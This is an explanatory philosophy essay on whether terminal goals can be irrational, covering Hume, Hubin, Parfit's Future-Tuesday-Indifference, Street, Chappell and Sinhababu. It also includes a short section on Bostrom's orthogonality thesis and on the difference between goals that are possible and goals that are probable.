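# Can a rational agent have an irrational goal, and can possible goals be ranked by probability?

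## What do "goal", "rational" and "probable" mean in this question?

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a goal can be irrational, or only the steps an agent takes towards it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot condemn what a person wants, and many philosophers still hold some version of that view. Others, including Derek Parfit and the followers of Immanuel Kant, think that goals can be irrational too. A separate question is whether some goals are more probable than others, among the unlimited number that a mind, human or otherwise, could have.

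One imaginary agent, Talia, can illustrate most of these terms. She intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, stipulate that the counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could put to better use. Suppose, going a little beyond their story, that she wants the count for its own sake and goes about it well. She divides the lawn into squares with string, writes down the total for each square and has no false beliefs about the lawn. If anything is wrong with her, the fault must lie in the goal, because nothing else is left to criticise.

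### Terminal and instrumental goals

On a given morning, Talia wants most things, such as the string, a sharp pencil and dry weather, because they help her with the count. These are instrumental goals, which an agent wants only because they serve another goal. The count is her terminal goal, which philosophers also call a final end or a basic desire. An instrumental goal can be part of the goal it serves rather than a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of playing a single measure of a sonata, which is a means to playing the sonata because it is part of it. Finishing one square of lawn is likewise part of finishing the count.

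*Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) classes a desire as instrumental or basic by its current relation to the person's other desires and beliefs, not by how it arose. In Hubin's example, a person has so often turned on a tap and then enjoyed a cool drink that she now simply wants to turn on taps. Thirst explains how she acquired the desire, but the desire no longer depends on thirst, so it is basic. A thirsty person who learns that the water is off loses interest in the tap, while Hubin's tap-turner may still want to turn it on. This is only a rough test, because a desire for something in itself can also fade when a belief changes, through some quirk of psychology.

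Talia resembles an earlier example from Rawls (1999). *A Theory of Justice* describes a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls remarks that anyone who met this man would try other explanations first. Perhaps he acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid dealing with people. In that case the counting is instrumental to being left alone, which he wants for its own sake. Even without the aversion, his goal is somewhat unclear, because he might want the count or the pleasure it brings him. Talia is a clearer case because she gets no great pleasure from counting.

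A terminal goal can also be called irrational because of its bad side effects, but this doesn't settle whether the goal itself is irrational. Hubin mentions a desire to watch the late show every night, which might interfere with things that matter more to the viewer. Someone who agrees with Hume can accept that criticism, because it concerns the desire's effect on the viewer's other desires. Hubin therefore calls a desire *noninstrumentally* irrational only if the criticism does not depend on the effects of having it. He reserves *intrinsically* irrational for a narrower class, in which the criticism depends on nothing outside the desire, including the person's beliefs and other desires. If Talia's counting makes her lose a job she cares about, she has an instrumental reason to get rid of the desire. The philosophical dispute is about whether anything would be wrong with the desire if it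 didn't harm anything she cared about.

The literature also uses "desire", "preference" and "utility function" to describe what an agent is after. A desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, is a state of mind with typical effects on how a person acts, feels and thinks. For example, Nora, who desires tea, tends to make herself a cup, and feels the urge for one if she goes without. A preference is comparative, as when Nora would rather have tea than coffee. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number, which is the average across its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is.

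Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses a function of this sort to represent the desires of an imaginary agent. It gives each complete way the world could be, W, a real number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies the agent's desires. Suppose Talia's function gives 1 to every world in which she finishes the count and 0 to every other, and she thinks that keeping a tally would raise her chance of finishing from 0.1 to 0.9. Keeping a tally then has an expected value of 0.9 and not keeping one has 0.1, so she wants to keep one, although her function assigns no value to tallies as such. Her instrumental goals come from her terminal goal and her beliefs, and the numbers don't measure whether the terminal goal is sensible.

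### Structural and substantive rationality

In Fogal and Worsnip's own story, Talia is less organised than in the version above. She knows that she will never finish unless she keeps a running tally, but she cannot be bothered, so she does not intend to keep one. She now seems to have two faults. First, she intends to do something she has no sufficient reason to do. This is a failure of *substantive* rationality, which means responding correctly to the reasons there are. Second, she intends an end but does not intend what she knows to be a necessary means to it. This is a failure of *structural* rationality, which means having beliefs, preferences and intentions that fit together.

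Fogal and Worsnip think the problem with Talia's missing tally is a clash inside her own mind, not one more case of ignoring a reason. On their view the count is not worth making, so she has no good reason to keep track of it and cannot be at fault for ignoring one.

People who disagree about most other things can still recognise a clash of this kind. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out in *Structural Rationality*, a survey of the field, that one can detect it without knowing the agent's situation or deciding which of the clashing attitudes she should give up. The subject matter hardly makes a difference either. Someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get there, and does not intend to take it has the same problem as the disorganised Talia. To judge whether medical school is a reasonable aim for her, one would have to know what information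 she has about her chances, the cost and whether she would like being a doctor. Structural criticism also typically requires a combination of attitudes, so it seldom applies to a single goal by itself.

An agent can do well on one standard and badly on the other. Fogal and Worsnip compare two brothers, Tom and Tim, who both believe that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom also believes that he cannot fly, while Tim believes that he can. Tim has one more belief than Tom that goes against all the evidence, so he is less rational in one way, but his beliefs are consistent and Tom's are not. The efficient Talia resembles Tim in that her starting point is questionable but everything else is in order.

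Substantive rationality, in Fogal and Worsnip's sense, also doesn't require being right about what is worth doing. They adapt Bernard Williams's example of someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for a gin and tonic. If the liquid looks and smells like gin and tonic and a barman has just served it, drinking it is unfortunate but not irrational. If it looks and smells like petrol and is sitting in a mechanic's garage, drinking it is irrational, even if the drinker sincerely believes it is gin. So the reasons that matter are the ones a person's evidence supports, which may differ from both the facts and her beliefs. The same holds for ends, so a person can have a worthless goal without being irrational if her evidence suggests it is worthwhile. Fogal and Worsnip note that their verdict on Talia assumes she has met no highly misleading evidence that counting grass is worthwhile.

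Whether a rational agent can have an irrational goal depends on whether "rational" and "irrational" are meant in the structural or the substantive sense. If both are structural, the answer is no almost by definition, because a goal that clashed with the agent's other attitudes would make the agent incoherent to that extent. The answer is also no if both are substantive, since anyone who has a goal without sufficient reason has failed to respond to reasons. People disagree about the mixed case, where "rational" is structural and "irrational" is substantive, and the question is whether an agent whose attitudes all fit together can have a goal that her reasons do not support.

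The encyclopedia entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient for this, and he intends to press it, so his attitudes are coherent. If an agent's reasons derive from the agent's desires, he ought to intend to press the button, but if they derive from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, he presumably ought not. A philosopher who holds the Humean view that no terminal goal is irrational in itself will say that the madman's goal is monstrous but involves no mistake of reason.

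Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, have used "rational" only in the structural sense. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that these writers do not deny the importance of what a person's reasons support on balance. They would use "ought" for that, and say that Talia ought not to count the grass, or lacks sufficient reason to, but is not irrational. It is debatable how much of this dispute is only about words. Either way, the disagreement with Hume's followers remains, since one can still ask whether there could be a reason against wanting a thing for its own sake.

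### Permissible, possible, probable

Even if Hume's followers are right that Talia's goal breaks no rule of reason, we can't infer how many people share it. A goal is *permissible* if an agent can have it without any failure of rationality. It is *possible* for a given mind if that mind could have it at all. How *probable* it is depends on what minds there are and how they come by their goals. Answering one of these questions need not settle the others. For example, Rawls holds that a moment's position in time is not in itself a reason to favour it over another moment. If he is right, the very common preference for having good things sooner is a mistake, so an attitude can be both highly probable and mistaken.

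In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is close to Talia. It is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He takes no position on whether a mind with a very strange goal would be irrational, because his thesis requires only that it could be intelligent. By "possible" he means logically possible, so the thesis does not imply that anyone could easily build a superintelligent agent with a goal of their choosing. He also accepts that not every mind can have every goal, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a very complicated one.

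The step from possible to probable is easier to take without noticing. In *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, Stuart Armstrong limits the thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes a looser sentence of Armstrong's, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". Armstrong probably meant that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but his critic thinks the words read much more naturally as a claim that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any motivation. These claims are very different, and the first does not support the second. A loaded die can land on one even if it lands on six nearly every time. Bostrom says explicitly that his thesis leaves room for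 predicting what particular agents will want and do.

The probability of a goal can also mean two things: the probability that some unspecified mind has it, or the probability that a particular agent has it, given what we know about that agent. Gallow considers the first, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He assumes that we know nothing about her intrinsic desires, and spreads a probability distribution over every function D that could represent them. He acknowledges that if people train Sia for a particular task, one might well think her more likely to want to perform that task than any of the countless other things she could have wanted, but he sets this point aside for the sake of his argument. The probability that an unspecified mind has a goal is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent with a known history has it.

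The probability that an unspecified mind has a given goal depends on whether we draw the mind from living humans, from all creatures that evolution could produce or from all programs that a computer could run. It also matters whether we ask about one mind or a whole population. If one person in a million had Talia's goal, a stranger would almost certainly not have it, but about eight thousand of the world's eight billion people would.

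Bayes' rule connects the probability of a goal before some piece of evidence with its probability afterwards. Write G for the hypothesis that the agent has a certain goal and E for the evidence, which might be something the agent did or a fact about where it came from. Then:

P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E)

In words, the probability of the goal given the evidence equals the probability of the evidence if the agent has the goal, times the probability of the goal before the evidence came in, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. P(G) is the *prior*, P(E | G) is the *likelihood* and P(G | E) is the *posterior*. In ordinary English "likelihood" means probability, but in Bayes' rule it means only the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To find the divisor P(E), one multiplies the prior of each goal the agent might have by its likelihood and adds up the results,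 so P(E) depends on the rival goals too.

For two rival goals G and H the divisor cancels, which leaves a simpler form:

P(G | E) / P(H | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | H)] × [P(G) / P(H)]

Evidence changes the relative probability of two goals only to the extent that one goal makes the evidence more probable than the other does. Rawls's man in the park might count grass because he loves counting it or because he dreads company. If he would spend his afternoons the same way in either case, watching him count leaves the relative probability of the two explanations at its prior value.

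## Why did Hume think no goal is contrary to reason?

Hume's best-known claim about goals comes from "Of the influencing motives of the will", a short section in Book II of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He denies that reason and passion fight each other, though he observes that philosophers and ordinary people often talk of such a fight and think people virtuous to the extent that they side with reason. He uses "passion" broadly, for desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger, hope and grief, so wanting something for its own sake counts as a passion.

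Hume first argues that reasoning cannot move anyone to act by itself. He recognises only two kinds of reasoning, one about abstract relations such as those of mathematics and one about causes and effects. A merchant uses the first kind to add up his accounts with someone, but only because he wants to know what he must pay. The second kind does not move people who are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because that would take an opposing impulse, and if reason could produce one, it could also start an action by itself. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

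Even if this is right, a goal could still be mistaken, since a criticism can be correct without moving anyone. Hume's other argument deals with that possibility. With one premise that he states later in the *Treatise*, it runs as follows:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood.
2. Only something that represents the world can be true or false, depending on whether it matches what it represents.
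3. A passion does not represent anything.
4. So a passion is neither true nor false.
5. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

Hume supports step 3 by saying that anger, like being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall, does not refer to any other object. A person's height is a fact about her, but it isn't a claim about anything, so it can't be false. If Talia, the grass-counter, believes that her lawn has a million blades and it has two million, her belief is false. Her wish to count them makes no claim about how many there are, so on Hume's view it can't be false.

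Hume accepts that, on his view, there is nothing contrary to reason in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Nor is it contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good for oneself. He thinks someone could have any of these preferences without making an error of reasoning, though he doesn't recommend them.

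Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The first is when it depends on believing in something that doesn't exist, as a fear of vampires does. The second is when it leads someone to choose means that won't work, because he is wrong about causes and effects. Someone who wears garlic to keep off vampires makes both mistakes. Even in these cases, Hume says, the judgment is strictly speaking what is unreasonable, not the passion. The passion usually gives way once the person sees the mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops longing for it when he is convinced that it doesn't.

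Hume explains the struggle against temptation, which feels like reason fighting passion, as a conflict between two passions. Some desires, such as kindness to children, the love of life and a general wish for what is good, are usually so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. When a student leaves a party early to revise, a calm desire has overcome a violent one. Hume calls the habit of acting on calm passions rather than violent ones "strength of mind".

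### Problems with the argument

Step 3 is hard to believe as it stands, because a desire for tea seems to be about tea, while being tall isn't about anything. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, adds that Hume's premises beg the question. Someone who believes in practical reasoning, which ends in an intention or a desire and not just in a belief, has no grounds to accept that reason deals only in truth and falsehood. She would also deny that all reasoning is either mathematical or about causes, because she thinks practical reasoning is a third kind.

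Millgram suggests that the premises seemed natural to Hume because of his theory of the mind. In the *Treatise*, Hume treats ideas as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them, so almost any change to a picture changes what it represents. If someone wrote "belief" across the sky in a mental image of a landscape, he would only have an image of a landscape with writing in the sky. Only the picture's brightness, which Hume calls vivacity, can vary without changing what the picture represents. Hume therefore uses vivacity to distinguish belief from imagination. Believing in a golden mountain takes a brighter picture than merely imagining one.

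Desire has no plausible place on this scale. Stronger evidence for the mountain makes the belief more vivid, but it doesn't turn the belief into a wish to own the mountain, and a fading wish doesn't turn into a belief. Hume can distinguish desires from beliefs only by denying that desires are pictures. Millgram concludes that philosophers who reject this theory of the mind can't use the argument that rests on it. Hume himself withdrew part of the theory in an appendix to the *Treatise*, where he admitted he was wrong to say that ideas of the same object differ only in vivacity.

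Hume's followers can replace step 3 with a more believable claim. Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". If Nora believes there is tea in the cupboard and there is none, her belief doesn't fit the world and she should give it up. If she *wants* there to be tea in the cupboard and there is none, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she can change the world to fit it by going to the shop. On this account, a desire is about something but is neither true nor false. Hubin notes in *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003) that the distinction is disputed. Even if it holds, it repairs only step 3, and step 1 has a more serious problem.

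Derek Parfit objects to step 1. He says there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so there is practical as well as theoretical rationality. Hubin, in his earlier paper on irrational desires, thinks that Hume silently assumes the opposite, and that stating the assumption openly comes close to refuting the argument. Hubin also replies on Hume's behalf that an irrational action always comes from irrational beliefs about its effects. Practical rationality would then be real, but it would be theoretical rationality applied to action.

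This reply fails because people can act irrationally without any mistaken belief. Hubin describes a gambler who cares only about his winnings and knows that the events he bets on are independent. He still bets in a way that would make sense only if they were connected, for instance by accepting poor odds on tails after a run of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts another example, from John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire, that he can escape only through the open window, and that he will die if he stays. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames kill him.

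Someone can also be rational despite a false belief, like the drinker who had good evidence that his glass of petrol was a gin and tonic. So a false belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of irrationality that the man in the hotel displays.

Hume could call the gambler's desire to bet that way unreasonable because the bets are a poor means to winning. But the gambler has made no false judgment, so Hume would have to admit that something can be contrary to reason without misrepresenting anything. Then the fact that goals represent nothing would no longer show that they can't be contrary to reason. His conclusion about goals might still be true, but he would need a different argument for it.

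### Was Hume a sceptic about practical reason?

Philosophers now use "Humean" mostly for instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning is only working out how to get what one already wants. On that view, the man in the burning hotel is irrational because he doesn't take the means to an end he has. Jean Hampton, Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have argued that Hume's position was more radical. On their reading, he denies that practical reason exists, so he can't call the man irrational.

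The main evidence for this reading is the argument itself. If passions can't be criticised because they represent nothing, the same should be true of intentions and actions, including the intention to take a necessary means. Millgram gives two examples. In the first, he wants a persimmon, realises that it is unripe and will taste chalky, and still wants it. In the second, he wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator and has no competing desire, but feels no inclination to fetch it. On the sceptical reading, he makes no mistake in either case. Most people's desires do respond to this sort of information, but that is just how people happen to work, and someone whose desires didn't respond would not be irrational.

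Hume's remark about the lesser good fits this reading. An instrumentalist can criticise someone who most wants to prosper but knowingly ruins himself, because he is acting against his own strongest desire. Hume says such a choice is not contrary to reason, and he makes no exception for people who want something else more than what they choose.

Other readers have found this hard to accept. Nicholas Sturgeon agreed that the sceptical account is in the text, but thought it "not worth taking seriously" and doubted that Hume took it seriously. Millgram replies that interpreters who correct a philosopher whenever he seems wrong will never learn anything surprising from him. Kieran Setiya also objected to the sceptical reading in *Hume on Practical Reason* (2004). Persu examines that paper together with Hampton's in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*.

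Defenders of the instrumentalist reading often argue that Hume says only that reason *alone* cannot produce action, which leaves room for reason combined with a desire. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises. If desires were simply the premises of practical reasoning, saying that reason alone cannot produce action would not identify any special limit on reason.

A better ground for doubt is that Hume uses "reason" to name one particular faculty. He can deny that passions can be judged by this faculty and still think that some ways of being moved are better than others, as his praise for strength of mind suggests. Whether to call such standards "practical reason" is then partly a question of words. Millgram also accepts that Hume may have changed his mind, because one of the arguments in Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* looks distinctly instrumentalist.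 But the sceptical interpretation still seems the stronger reading of this section of the *Treatise*, because the conclusion it attributes to Hume is the one his premises would support.

*Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) claims that Hume's arguments rule out instrumental reason too, and that one can rebuild them from assumptions modern instrumentalists make. This is a bolder claim than Millgram's, since he thinks the arguments depend on a theory of mind that nobody now holds. Either way, instrumentalists can't use Hume's argument to defend Talia's goal and then call her irrational for not keeping a tally, unless they have a reason for treating ends and means differently.

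### Hubin's repaired view

Hubin gives up Hume's argument but keeps most of his conclusion, in a view he calls neo-Humean. On this view, an action can be irrational even when the beliefs behind it are fine, as the gambler's is, but only because it is a poor means to the agent's own ends. We can also criticize desires, including basic ones, for their effects. Hubin mentions John Stuart Mill's paradox of happiness, in which people who aim above all at their own happiness are less likely to achieve it. Such people have an instrumental reason to start caring about other things for their own sake.

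Hubin denies that a basic desire can be *rationally impotent*. A desire is rationally impotent if having it does nothing to make acting on it rational. Even if Talia's counting threatens a job she cares about, Hubin thinks her desire to count still gives her some reason to count, although her other desires may outweigh it.

Hubin limits this claim to desires that are logically possible to satisfy. A mathematician might want to prove a statement that, unknown to anyone, has no proof. Given her beliefs, it is rational for her to try. But Hubin points out that advisers usually correct a person's beliefs while leaving her ends alone. For example, an adviser who knows that a company will crash should tell a friend who wants to make money not to buy its shares. An adviser who knew that the proof was impossible could not recommend anything to the mathematician, because nothing she could do would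 be a means to her end. Hubin sets such cases aside because the dispute is about people like the one who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger, and that preference is logically possible to satisfy.

Hubin appeals to what he calls a *burden of introduction*. Because the neo-Humean view is plausible at first sight, its critics must introduce a theory on which some basic desires are irrational in themselves. Philosophers can then judge that theory on its merits, with no presumption on either side. Hubin doesn't want to rely on the burden of proof, which would let his side win whenever the arguments were inconclusive. He considers theories by Richard Brandt, Richard Norman and Parfit, rejects all three, and concludes that it is reasonable to accept the neo-Humean view, though he does not claim to have proved that no satisfiable basic desire is impotent.

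This is a fair rule for deciding who must argue first, but it gives the neo-Humean very little support once the critics have made their case. Hubin's position then depends entirely on his replies to the three theories, and a better theory would reopen the question. His starting point can also be challenged, because someone who finds the preference about the finger obviously irrational won't agree that the neo-Humean view is more plausible at first sight. They could ask Hubin for a theory that explains away the apparent irrationality. At most, the argument entitles people to hold the neo-Humean view until a rival succeeds.

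Hubin later raised a difficulty of his own in *Desires, Whims and Values*, using Gary Watson's case of a normally loving mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. On the standard neo-Humean view, she has some reason to do it, but her other reasons far outweigh it. Hubin thinks this sort of answer works for many strange desires, because people may fail to notice a very weak reason, just as a passenger in a speedboat can't feel whether a feeble second propeller is pushing against the main one. But an urge like the mother's could be strong and persistent, and then the reason it provided would not be weak. He now finds it more natural to say that she has no reason at all to act on it.

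His solution distinguishes a person's desires from her values, which are the concerns by which she defines herself. He proposes that every basic desire provides a reason unless it conflicts with the agent's values. He doesn't limit reasons to values because, if he feels like splashing through puddles on the way home from a formal event and nothing he cares about stands in the way, he seems to have some reason to do it, even though he doesn't value puddle-splashing.

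This qualifies his earlier claim, since some basic desires give no reason to act. But the mother's urge gives her no reason because it conflicts with her own values, not because it violates a standard that applies to everyone. If someone's values were in harmony with destroying the world, Hubin's amended view would give no grounds for calling that goal irrational.

### Can a Humean explain irrational action?

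Korsgaard raises a different problem, about actions rather than goals. Many Humeans hold both a theory of action and a theory of rationality, which Sinhababu (2011) states in matching terms in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. According to the first, people do whatever maximises their expected desire satisfaction, and according to the second, it is rational to do so. If both are true, everyone always does what is rational, so there can be no one like the man in the burning hotel.

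Korsgaard's example is Howard, who is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He doesn't secretly want to die young, and he has made no mistake about the facts. He admits that living long and happily would be better for him than being spared the needle. Howard seems clearly irrational. Korsgaard argues that Hume can't say so, because Hume identifies a person's end with what the person wants most, and seems to judge that by what the person does.

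Some philosophers think nobody can fail in this way. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay defends scepticism about the supposed rule that one must take the means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think this kind of incoherence is conceptually impossible. On this view, a person who won't take what he knows to be a necessary means doesn't really intend the end, so the man on the windowsill no longer intends to live.

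Sinhababu thinks that a Humean can keep both theories and still call Howard irrational if the two theories measure desires differently. Howard's actions depend on the *momentary force* of his desires, which is how strongly they move him when he acts. What it is rational for him to do depends on their *standing strength*, which stays the same whether or not he is thinking about them. The two can differ because vivid images increase a desire's force, as Hume observed. For example, people are more tempted by a dessert on a tray in front of them than by one listed on a menu, and more afraid of a needle in the clinic than at home.

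Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that Howard's desire to live past fifty has a standing strength of 100 and his aversion to the injections has a standing strength of 10. Without treatment he has no chance of living past fifty, and with it his chance is 0.9. Each desire counts in proportion to how much the treatment changes the probability of satisfying it, so the standing value of having the injections, compared with refusing them, is:

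0.9 × 100 − 1 × 10 = 80

Since this is positive, the rational thing to do is to have them. In the clinic, however, Howard pictures the needle vividly, and the force of his aversion rises to 120. Old age is too remote to picture clearly, so the force of his desire for it stays at 100. The balance of forces is now:

0.9 × 100 − 1 × 120 = −30

Howard therefore refuses, which is irrational by the standard of his own standing desires. If the sight of the needle had raised his aversion only to 50, the balance would have been +40, and he would have had the treatment despite his fear. On Sinhababu's account, he would then have acted resolutely, because a strong desire that remained calm would have overpowered a weaker one that had flared up.

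Sinhababu has evidence for standing strengths apart from Howard's case, so they aren't invented just to get the right answer about him. A man who is trying to give up smoking may light a cigarette whenever he is in a smoky bar. People still say, even while he is asleep, that he wants to quit more than he wants to smoke, and this stronger desire explains why he stays away from such bars. The bar makes him more likely to smoke, but it doesn't seem to give him a better reason to. Sinhababu suggests that depression, like unequal vividness, can cause irrational action by keeping someone from acting on her strongest standing desire.

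Sinhababu departs from Hume by treating Howard as irrational, since Hume said that choosing one's acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason. Korsgaard, who had anticipated this kind of solution, says that if Howard ought to do what he "really" wants and not what he is most moved to do at the moment, there must be a requirement of reason to follow his "real" desires, which goes beyond the requirement to take the means to one's ends.

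Sinhababu replies that rationality was always supposed to be about satisfying desires, and that a Humean can take these to be standing desires. He has not added any test for which desires are rational to have. But he has to abandon one traditional argument for the Humean view, which starts from the premise that an action is rational only if the agent is most motivated to do it. That premise would make Howard's refusal rational again. Giving up the argument matters because the Humean view attracts people partly by closely linking reasons to motivation. Hubin (1999), in *What's special about humeanism*, argues against Korsgaard that Humean theories do have a special connection between reasons and motivation, though both defenders and critics have sometimes misunderstood it.

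Sinhababu successfully answers the charge that Humeanism makes irrational action impossible, but it is less clear that he explains why Howard's standing desires should have authority over his fear. *Efficacia riflessiva*, an article about Sinhababu's later book *Humean Nature*, makes the related complaint that his reductive approach can't account for rational deliberation or the agent's authority.

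His own answer is that standing strength fits our intuitions about rational action better than momentary force does. He recommends that Humeans defend their theory of rationality in the same way, and he follows Mark Schroeder in setting aside cases where intuitions are likely to be unreliable. But many people also find it intuitively irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, even if the preference is calm, stable and stronger than anything else the person wants. A Humean who relies on intuition to condemn Howard's refusal needs some reason to distrust intuition in this case.

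## Can a goal be irrational because of what it aims at?

Someone who thinks it irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger needs to say what is wrong with the preference. Its strangeness isn't enough, since plenty of harmless tastes are strange. Derek Parfit thought some preferences are irrational because they are arbitrary. Richard Norman thought a want gives no reason to act if nobody can make sense of it. Richard Brandt thought a desire is irrational if it would disappear once the person vividly understood the facts. Hubin rejected these three theories when he defended the neo-Humean view.

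### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would. He has no theory about Tuesdays, and he doesn't think that pain hurts less on them. If he must choose between agony next Tuesday and mild pain next Wednesday, he chooses the agony. Parfit calls this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

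Parfit argues that the man prefers the agony simply because it will come on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. Preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. Parfit makes a similar complaint about someone who cares greatly about people less than a mile away and not at all about anyone further off, because that person also draws an arbitrary line.

Hubin replies that a distinction is arbitrary only relative to a point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be arbitrary from the moral point of view, but not from that of prudence. The man's indifference is arbitrary from the point of view of prudence, which treats Tuesdays and Wednesdays alike. But to show that the indifference is irrational, Parfit would have to show that reason requires everyone to adopt that point of view, or another that treats all days alike. Hubin thinks the indifference might be rational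 even if it were arbitrary from every point of view except the man's own, because reason might not require anyone to adopt any of the others.

Parfit could challenge the man to justify his indifference, but Hubin thinks nobody can justify a basic desire. If the man said that pain on Tuesdays is unimportant because Tuesdays are special, his indifference would depend on that belief and on a wish to ignore pain on special days, so it wouldn't be basic. Hubin says that Parfit needs a sense of "reason" in which ordinary people have a reason for their basic concerns and the man has none for his.

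Parfit could naturally say that the reason to avoid agony is how it feels. Agony feels the same on a Tuesday as on any other day, so the reason to avoid it would be the same too. In an earlier paper, *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1983), he considers this argument as an objection to a more common attitude. He imagines Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer, and so puts off pains even when he knows that the delay will make them much worse. Parfit says the best objection to Proximus is that a mere difference in *when* a pain occurs makes no difference to how painful it is.

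But Parfit warns that the same argument counts against ordinary self-interest, because a mere difference in *who* feels a pain doesn't make it less painful either. Someone who thinks it rational to care more about his own pain than a stranger's can't use the argument against Proximus or the man who ignores Tuesdays.

Parfit also thinks that timing may sometimes matter. He imagines waking up in a hospital where patients must have a very painful operation without an anaesthetic and then take a drug that makes them forget it. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. He would much prefer to have had the ten-hour operation yesterday, and he expects most people would agree.

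Memory loss doesn't explain this. In a second version without the drug, the choice is between five hours of pain yesterday with none to come, and two hours yesterday with one more today. Most people would still prefer the first, although it means five hours of pain instead of three. The uselessness of worrying about the past doesn't fully explain the preference either. Worrying is also useless for prisoners who know they will be tortured this afternoon whatever they do, but they don't feel as if the torture were already over.

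Few people think it irrational to prefer that one's pain be in the past. If it isn't irrational, then it can be rational to care about when a pain happens even though the timing doesn't change how it feels. So the man who ignores Tuesdays is not irrational merely because he takes timing into account. His critic has to explain why it can matter whether a pain is past or future but not whether it falls on a Tuesday. Most people would readily accept this distinction, since the names of the days are only a convention. But it is a judgment about which differences are important, and Hubin asks why reason requires everyone to share it.

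Parfit also says that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. Hubin agrees that some things are desirable for their own sake, whether morally, aesthetically or prudentially. But he points out that these standards are independent of what any particular person wants, and that one can always invent a standard that any set of desires fails. He adds that even if one standard were correct, it would be more natural to call a desire that failed it mistaken than irrational, just as a false belief can be rational.

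### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls someone an "ideally coherent eccentric" if he values something bizarre but his attitudes fit together perfectly. She thinks that when we imagine such a person in enough detail, he seems strange but not clearly irrational. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two ways Street fills in the details of the Tuesday case.

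On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid some lesser pain later in the week. On Tuesday he regrets the arrangement and tries to cancel it. This reading is closer to Parfit's own description, in which the man minds Tuesday's pain when Tuesday comes. Street says that the man's earlier and later selves are in effect at war, and Chappell compares the case to a new agent taking over the body every Tuesday. Something is clearly wrong here, but it may be the conflict between the man's preferences at different times, which can also lead him to make trades that are certain to leave him worse off. We might also feel that the man on Monday is wronging the man on Tuesday. Neither complaint shows that his aim on Monday is irrational in itself.

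On the other reading, the man doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street suggests that he would stay calm while in pain and wouldn't suffer from it in the usual way. Chappell calls this man Indy and compares him to a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy's detachment is part of a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some odd turn in evolution, and happens to fall on Tuesdays. It seems sensible for him to schedule his pains for days when they won't trouble him.

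Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His pains on Tuesdays also feel different from his pains on other days, so he may be responding to that difference rather than to the day itself.

Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, on which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preferences refer to Tuesday by name. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, his pain is as agonising as ever. Chappell then asks him to choose between two sessions in an experience machine, which can give a person any experience. In the first, he suffers intensely on Tuesday, and the operators deceive him about the date if necessary so that he can't detach himself from the pain. In the second, he suffers moderately on Wednesday.

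A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering on Tuesday. If Indy does so, he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses Wednesday, he is being sensible, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

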